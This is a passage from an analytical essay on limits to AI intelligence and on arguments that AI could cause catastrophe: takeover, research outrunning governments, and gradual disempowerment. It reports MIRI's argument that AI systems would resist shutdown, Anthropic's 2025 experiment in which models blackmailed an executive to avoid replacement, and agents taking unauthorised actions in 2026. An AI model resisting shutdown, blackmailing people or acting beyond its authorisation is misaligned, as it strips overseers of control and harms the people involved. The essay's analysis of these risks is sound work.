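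The point about notebooks is good. AlphaFold is a less suitable example because it learned from more than 100,000 known protein structures, so it isn't evidence about learning from few examples. But it solved a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, despite being inefficient by Chollet's measure, so a limit on learning efficiency need not limit what machines can achieve.

### Speed, memory and copies

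Speed, memory and the number of copies have no optimum of this kind. Twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of a program. The AI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem together did about a century of work in under four days. As Noahpinion points out, the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, while people can build more data centres whenever they are willing to pay for them.

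Walsh doubts that speed amounts to intelligence. He argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) answers that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training. He adds that an old processor too slow to recognise live speech could do so if it ran faster, and that most IQ tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher.

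The speech example shows that speed sometimes turns failure into success, but this works because a method for recognising speech already exists and the processor only has to finish in time. The dog seems to have no method for chess, so more time helps only if it can find one. Copying is limited in a similar way, because a thousand copies of one program can try a thousand approaches at once but all have the same blind spots.

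Unlike the dog, a program that is already a competent researcher could achieve far more than any human team by running faster and in more copies, at least on work that it can divide up and check. This would be true even if its learning efficiency never improved.

### Limits from physics

Greater speed, more memory and more copies all take more computing, and physics limits how much computing anyone can have. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one binary digit must release a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts for about 10¹⁵ small calculations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. Each calculation changes something like a thousand digits, so the chip uses a few hundred thousand times Landauer's minimum per digit. If engineers doubled the efficiency of chips every two years,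 they would reach the minimum in under forty years. To go further, they would have to cool the machines or design them to erase fewer digits, which is possible in principle.

The limits from quantum mechanics are much further off. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. The physicist Seth Lloyd refined this limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer. That is more than 10³² times what an H100 manages per kilogram, which is very roughly 10¹⁸ operations on single bits a second. Nobody could build Lloyd's computer, because it would have to use all the energy in its own mass and would behave like a bomb.

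A large machine, like an elephant, is slowed by the time signals take to cross it. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the Earth's diameter, and a modern chip completes more than 100 million steps in that time. The parts of a planet-sized machine would therefore have to do most of their thinking separately, like the members of a society.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same reasoning to the whole universe. A system's energy limits how many operations it can perform each second, and its entropy, roughly a measure of how many ways its parts can be arranged, limits its memory. He calculates that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. If current physics is right, computing power can't grow without limit.

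### When a distant limit matters

Yampolskiy had listed these physical limits himself in 2015, a year before Walsh's paper. In his reply to Walsh he argues that they may be so far away that they make no practical difference, and that growth in machine intelligence could look like an explosion all the same. (He also suggests that the constants of physics might change, which is too speculative to help.)

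This is right about the next few decades, but over longer periods rapid growth can reach even distant limits. Closing a gap of 10³² would take about 110 doublings, or a little over two centuries at one doubling every two years. If computing power grew faster than that, it would have to stop growing sooner.

Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about shrinking gains. Like Chalmers, Walsh points out that a machine could improve itself infinitely often and still gain only a limited amount. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series

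1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …

Growth can have no mathematical limit and still stop for all practical purposes. The sum of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., eventually passes any number, but it passes 10 only at the 12,367th term and 100 only after about 10⁴³ terms. A machine that had added one term every second since the Big Bang would have reached about 41.

### Searches that double with every choice

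For some problems, the number of possible solutions grows too fast for any computer to check them all. Suppose a delivery company has 50 possible sites for depots and wants to find the cheapest set to open. Each site can be opened or not, so there are 2⁵⁰ sets, about a million billion. A computer that checks a billion sets a second would need 13 days to try them all. Each extra site doubles the number of sets, so 20 more sites multiply it by about a million, and a computer a million times faster could handle only 70 sites in the same time. With 400 sites there are about 10¹²⁰ sets, which matches the number of operations in Lloyd's estimate for the universe.

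Some critics infer that a superintelligence would be only slightly more capable than people, but the essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this inference fails at nearly every step. One reason is that hardly anyone needs to try every possibility. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. A route that close to the shortest is good enough for a company that wants cheap deliveries.

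Gwern also argues that these limits don't stop machines from surpassing people. Brains face the same explosion of possibilities, and people cope by using rules of thumb that evolution happened to provide. A machine with better rules of thumb could outdo people without solving every hard problem perfectly. Faster hardware can also help, as can changing the problem, as when engineers put markings on a warehouse floor because robots see less well than people.

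In *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objects that complexity theory is still a decent guide to how hard a problem is, especially for typical cases and approximate answers. Walsh likewise says that some problems are hard even to approximate well. There are also problems that no computer can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Yampolskiy answers that superintelligence doesn't require solving those, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. These results rule out omnipotence, but they give no reason to expect the upper limit of intelligence to be near the human level.

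### Forecasts and experiments

Chaos limits prediction in much the same way. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in the forecast. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about twenty days. A more intelligent forecaster might make better use of the measurements, but can't recover information they don't contain.

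Noahpinion quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that people are already close to this kind of limit in many areas. A simple case is a biased coin that lands heads at random 60 per cent of the time. Always guessing heads is right 60 per cent of the time, and a superintelligence that saw only the earlier tosses could do no better. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be able to meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

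That is a claim about how much of an election is like the coin, and people have often mistaken their own ignorance for chance. Eclipses looked unpredictable until astronomers found the pattern. People can also deal with an uncertain future by controlling events instead of predicting them. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A public health agency that can't predict where measles will break out can still vaccinate everyone.

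Controlling something also takes time and resources, and someone has to find out what works. Even if a machine could design a drug instantly, doctors would still have to test it on patients, which can take years. More intelligence could help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work or by finding early signs of success, but it can't shorten the wait to see how a patient is doing after five years.

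### Whether more intelligence already achieves less

Some writers think added intelligence is already bringing smaller gains. Noahpinion considers today's AI more intelligent than people, but notes that most people live much as before and that productivity growth is decent but not amazing. It quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who says that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be incremental. In his view, reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but produces no new ones. It works superbly in programming and mathematics, where the gaps are well behaved, and much less well in complex systems, which include most of what matters.

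OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, holds nearly the opposite view. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes his claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". On this account, a tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit multiplies the value to society by ten, value grows as fast as resources, but if each unit only doubles it, value falls behind. So the fact that each unit takes ever more resources doesn't show that returns are diminishing. The essay objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in units. Altman's claim is easier to test without them, by checking whether ten times the resources bring more or less than ten times the value.

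Gwern argues that small advantages often have large consequences. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who earns one percentage point a year more than others can become a billionaire. He also compares animals' neuron counts. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but seems far less than eleven times as intelligent, so each added neuron appears to add less intelligence than the one before. Yet humans, who have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, control the planet.

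The comparison shows that larger brains can have enormous effects despite diminishing returns, but it can't show that the next step up would too. Much of our power also comes from the knowledge outside our brains, which Chollet emphasised.

The main alternative to Sosin's explanation is that something other than intelligence is limiting results. Noahpinion reports that the writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument using the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 per cent of the project's cost, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. But intelligence can also be applied to bottlenecks, for example to find a cheaper way of enriching uranium,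 which would have saved more money than closing Los Alamos.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If two hospitals both had fast laboratories and quick approval for trials, but one had a good AI system and the other a far better one, they should get similar results in complex diseases if Sosin is right, and the hospital with the better system should get better results if frictions are the problem. Added intelligence brought a rush of results in mathematics in 2026, but that fits both explanations, because mathematics has few frictions and is also one of the subjects where Sosin expects intelligence to work well. Medicine would be a better test, but it would take a long time.

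## How much of the claim arguments for catastrophe need

None of the main arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe requires intelligence to grow without limit. Some require machines far more intelligent than people, but others require only machines that can do most jobs more cheaply than people, or systems about as capable as today's.

The predicted outcomes also differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but have no real influence over civilisation's future.

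### One system outgrows its rivals

In the best-known argument, one AI system improves so fast that nobody can keep it in check, then pursues goals that conflict with human survival. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* names Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as a leading source for scenarios in which a fast leap in intelligence gives an AI dominance over humanity.

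The leap has to be fast because a lead of a few months gives a large advantage only when progress is fast. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the amount of research its AI systems can do doubles every year, they can do 1.4 times as much as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they can do 64 times as much. A ceiling would ruin the argument only if it was low. But the rival would reach the same ceiling six months later, so the leading system would have to use its advantage before then.

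Yudkowsky and Nate Soares need less than this. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself into a superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but say their argument doesn't depend on it. The argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, however long that takes.

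They also accept that physics sets limits. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* puts those limits far above what the brain can do and suggests that a strong advantage in one or two respects might be decisive. Their main example is speed. A transistor can switch a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If the work of one nerve signal took a thousand switches in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. This is an estimate of what is physically possible rather than a description of current systems.

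### Research that outruns governments

The second argument is that AI systems will take over AI research, and AI will then change faster than governments can respond. Suppose a government takes three years to write a rule and put it into force. If AI keeps advancing at its earlier pace, the rule will apply to systems three years more advanced than the ones its authors had in mind. At double that pace, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, the gap will equal six years of progress at the earlier pace, and at ten times that pace it will equal thirty.

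*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The first term is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences. The second is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the formula is shorthand. A growing gap isn't in itself a disaster, because the safeguards may have had margin to spare. A gap that stays the same may already be dangerous.

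This argument requires self-improvement to continue only until AI outpaces the institutions. The automated researchers don't have to be far more intelligent than human ones if there are enough of them. The systems they build might eventually far surpass the human level, but people could lose control before then, since even limited systems can be hard to control if they are widely deployed or connected to important decisions.

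### People lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe with no sudden jump in ability and no machine plotting to take power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

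In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Consumers have money to spend mostly because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money stops going to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of those profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

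People might get richer while this happened. If their total income grew by 2 per cent a year in an economy growing by 10 per cent, they would be 2.7 times as rich after fifty years, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 2 per cent of what it had been. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

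A company can replace an employee with a machine that does the job almost as well for a tenth of the price. The argument therefore depends more on how many kinds of work machines can do than on whether they become superintelligent. If machines never acquire the practical skills and judgement that Denning and others think they lack, people will keep the work that requires those abilities, and some bargaining power with it.

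Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out social conflict. They include feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but none that slows it down, as if people would watch their position decline without organising against it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the pressures reinforce each other, so people who try to use the state to protect their jobs find that the companies influence the state too. This explains why resistance might fail but doesn't show that it would, and Jedlička is right that past societies have often changed how they used a technology.

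He instead expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval, much as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a case, though they don't present it as one. If companies and students expect AI to take over a profession, they stop investing in the skills it requires, which makes the replacement more likely. This can happen even if the claim about machine intelligence is false, as long as people believe it.

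### Harm from systems like today's

The last argument depends on none of the five assumptions. A person can do serious damage with an AI system that works as its developers intended, or a system can do something nobody authorised. AI agents took unauthorised actions against real organisations in 2026, which is evidence that AI can cause some harm without superhuman intelligence.

This argument also supports the weakest conclusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and in very different circumstances. An argument for extinction has to explain why attempts to stop the harm, survive it and recover from it would all fail, and the 2026 incidents don't provide that explanation.

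The table sets the four arguments against the five assumptions.

| Argument | Intelligence is one quantity | Machines reproduce human intelligence | Machines exceed the human level | Machines raise themselves | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system outgrows its rivals | No | Results only, in the abilities that give power | Yes, far, in at least some abilities | Yes for Bostrom's fast leap; no for Yudkowsky and Soares | No |
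| Research outruns governments | No | Results only, in AI research | Not necessarily far | Yes, for a few years | No |
| People lose influence gradually | No | Results only, in most kinds of work | No, if machines are cheaper | No | No |
| Harm from systems like today's | No | No | No | No | No |

### Critics of superintelligence

Kelly's essay on The Technium calls the fear of an AI takeover a myth because he finds no evidence for the assumptions behind it, including growth without limit. Going by the table, his objection to unlimited growth counts against none of the four arguments. His objection to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back, is stronger. He writes that no AI could work out nuclear fusion in a day by thinking through every past and current experiment in nuclear fission. If a system has to wait for experiments, its rivals have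 time to catch up and governments have time to act, so this objection counts against the first two arguments but does little against the others.

His own forecast helps the argument about gradual loss. He expects a great variety of artificial minds, each better than people at some things but none better at everything. He compares this with the industrial revolution, after which machines together could outdo any person's physical feats, though no single machine could outdo them all. Those machines still took over most heavy labour, and a collection of specialised minds could likewise take over most office work.

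In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes and answers a related objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker complains that predictions of doom treat intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Any real system, he says, is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

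Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously, replies that each of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last. He says progress will "no doubt" level off eventually, but that nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just before the human level. He cites a 2017 joke paper that argued machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

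This deals with the objection to a single scale as long as the machine is ahead in every ability that matters. It doesn't deal with Pinker's point about observation, which, like Kelly's, concerns how fast a machine could gain power. Since Alexander expects progress to level off, he and Pinker disagree only about where the limit of intelligence might be, not about whether it has one.

Other critics reject superintelligence but accept that AI poses some dangers. Thorstad describes a panel that scorned the singularity hypothesis and preferred to concentrate on problems with better evidence, such as bias and labour market distortions. Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with a similar concern about the labour market.

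### Being intelligent and wanting to dominate

LeCun's objection concerns motives. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an urge to dominate. In The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, LeCun adds that the most intelligent person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. According to The Decoder, he made the same point on the December 2025 podcast where he attacked the idea of general intelligence.

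People who believe in the danger conceded the point about instincts long ago. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) saw no reason to expect machines to lust for power, but argued that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources, including resources that people are using. MIRI's *The Problem* applies similar reasoning to being switched off. A system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, so a capable system that pursues its goal persistently will treat a shutdown as an obstacle. MIRI's example of persistence is the chess program Stockfish, which finds another way to win whenever an opponent blocks its plan.

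The reply leaves out that Stockfish never tries to stop anyone from closing the program, because its goal and moves are confined to the board. A system resists being switched off only if it pursues a goal in the wider world and takes account of its own place there. MIRI expects developers to build such systems because long, difficult tasks require them. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that not every capable AI must seek power.

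The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic put models into fictional companies, and some, without being told to, blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. But the researchers had deliberately left them few options besides failing or doing harm, so the result can't show how often a model would behave like this in ordinary use.

LeCun's objection is therefore a serious challenge to the first argument, and to the second where the danger is that the new systems will act against people. It doesn't apply to the other two. In the gradual scenario, companies and governments hand over decisions because they benefit from doing so, which doesn't require machines to want anything. People who misuse AI supply the bad motives themselves. LeCun and Zador allow for this in their Scientific American essay, where they complain that takeover stories distract from "more mundane but far more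 likely risks".

### Whether an explosion would make a difference

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued that it may matter little whether an intelligence explosion occurs. He thinks that if one is possible, it will happen, because people could slow AI down but not stop it. Halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Once it began, research on making AI safe would immediately fall behind. Smith also doubts that anyone could easily tell an explosion from what is already happening. In three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects that at this rate, machines will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even without an explosion.

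Other writers care most about those few years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives superintelligence in 2027 a substantial but less than even chance, and says he has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well that soon. "We need more time," he writes. He reports that Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter estimated that three years of work on nearly human-level systems, before they became obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover about a third as likely.

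Whether Smith is right depends on how long it will take to make the systems safe. Suppose an explosion is two years away and halving the pace makes it four. If researchers need three years for the safety work, they finish in time only because of the delay. If they need one year or ten, the delay doesn't change whether they finish in time. Nobody knows how long they need, and Smith gives no reason to think it is outside the range where a delay helps. Slower progress also gives people more chances to correct mistakes. A government that revises its rules every year can do so ten times if an advance takes ten years, but only once if it takes one.

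Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Smith that speed doesn't affect the outcome, but draw the opposite conclusion about what to do. They think AI may cross a threshold like the one Hall described, and compare it to the point where a nuclear chain reaction runs away. Since nobody knows how close AI is to such a threshold, they want people to act before the danger is visible. MIRI, where both work, wants governments to halt development. Smith thinks governments can't do this, a disagreement about politics more than about intelligence.

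Slowing down would help less with the dangers described in the other two arguments. It would give voters and governments more time to share out the profits of automation, but the incentive to replace people would remain. And building new systems more slowly would do nothing to stop people from misusing the ones already available.
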